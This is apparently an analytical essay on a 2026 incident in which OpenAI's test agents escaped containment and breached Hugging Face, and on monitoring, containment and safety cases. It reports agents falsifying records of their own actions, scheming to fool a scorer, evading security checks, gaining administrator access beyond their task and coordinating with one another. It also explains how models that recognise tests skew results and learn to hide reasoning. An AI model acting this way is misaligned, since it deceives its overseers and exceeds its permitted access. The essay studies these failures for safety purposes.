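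GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the classifying, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. The numbers are much better evidence that curiosity about the scorer was widespread than of why any particular agent joined.

The agents' reasoning is also evidence about deception. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified some of the records of their own actions, apparently as small trials. When they discussed such tampering in their reasoning, their aim was to fool the scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. The investigators warn that they could have missed stronger examples or subtler falsification. Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

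The largest gap concerns training. According to the news site The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover those questions. One researcher said that OpenAI's agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which could explain why they obeyed requests on the message board, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue this.

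Some of what went wrong had causes other than the lack of an explanation. Monitoring could have stopped the agents before anyone understood them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI states that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

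### Which responses needed the motive?

Most of the responses required people to know what the agents had done, or could do, but not why.

| 2026 | Response | What people had to know |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | OpenAI pauses some evaluations, works on a security flaw and erases the agents' earlier messages | Agents had gained access they shouldn't have |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents | Intruders were in its systems |
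| July–August | OpenAI halts risky workloads, tightens isolation and pauses some training | Its containment had failed |
| August | OpenAI expands monitoring | Which actions are dangerous or forbidden |
| From late August | OpenAI plans changes to how it trains models | What in training encourages the behaviour |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did worse on tests of honesty and staying within its instructions |

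Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI's help. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI's August measures included a rule for acting without an explanation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity and actions to detect signs of danger, not to explain them. If the system raises an alarm about a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

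OpenAI's response in early July shows what can happen when a repair addresses only the symptom. Agents were already leaving one another messages when their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI worked on the flaw that had given them administrator access and moved to a fresh copy of the shared system, which erased the messages, then approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again, and by 13 July they had regained administrator access. Erasing the messages hadn't removed the cause, since agents still had impossible tasks, a shared system and a tendency to seek help from one another.

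OpenAI could have done better without fully explaining its models. It could have found out about the shared system or the impossible tasks and removed either one. That would still have left the agents' tendency to behave this way, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents used several channels besides the main board. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI dates the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach, and considers it a failure of alignment as much as of security. The early date suggests that the July test was not the whole cause.

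Some repairs would depend on the agents' exact motive. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could try to keep answers out of their reach. If they were worried about the scorer, restricting access to answers would have achieved little, and telling them how scoring worked might have done more. But the training changes that OpenAI later recommended, such as not rewarding models for cheating, make sense in either case. They depend on the broader hypothesis that training had taught models to pursue a passing score by forbidden means.

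Starting a pause requires less knowledge than ending one. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful outputs, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The failure of containment was reason enough to stop, but to restart safely, the company needed either containment that would hold or grounds for thinking the model wouldn't try to escape.

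Better containment alone could not be relied on. In September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### A case for continuing to train

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes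 them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would make this argument earlier, during training, when a model has no customers but can already do harm.

A safety case has to show that continuing is acceptable, and it can do much of this without explaining any output. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft. Its initial guidelines, summarised in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express), cover containment, monitoring and training. These areas differ in how much they require knowing why a model behaves as it does.

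Containment depends least on explaining why a model acts as it does. A developer can test containment by having strong models try to escape and recording whether they succeed. The test doesn't require knowing why a model would try to escape, but it shows only what the tested models managed, so the developer has to repeat it as models improve.

Monitoring requires knowing a little more about why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI recommends against showing a model's chain of thought to the automated graders that reward it, because a model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to stop writing it down and cheat anyway. A safety case that relied on reading the chain of thought would therefore have to show that training had not taught the model to hide its reasoning.

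To interpret test results, testers need to know how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. The guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further training. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 2% of the rest. Testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, a tenth of what they should expect in use. If recognition didn't affect behaviour, the same 90% wouldn't distort the results. A threshold for recognition alone is a sensible precaution, but the safety case also needs an experiment that shows how recognition affects behaviour. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) proposed using evaluations to argue that a model isn't hiding its abilities and aims, and such an experiment is especially important for safety cases of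 that kind.

Past incidents need the most explanation. A developer that claims to have fixed one should be able to name a cause and show that the behaviour stops when the cause is removed and returns when it is restored. It should then test the repaired model under different conditions. The guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would have spared Wijk and colleagues some of their doubts. If OpenAI had needed a safety case for the restart on 7 July, it could have shown that the old messages were gone, but it would have had much more trouble arguing that the agents wouldn't start again.

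OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on isolation during training, with no live internet access, because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". This is reasonable when little is known about why a model behaves as it does. But a model has to leave isolation to be useful, and OpenAI expects to rely more on alignment as its models gain access to more of the world. Its safety arguments will then depend increasingly on claims about why a model behaves well. OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review those claims, whereas the outside investigators in August had no mandate to examine how training had produced the behaviour.
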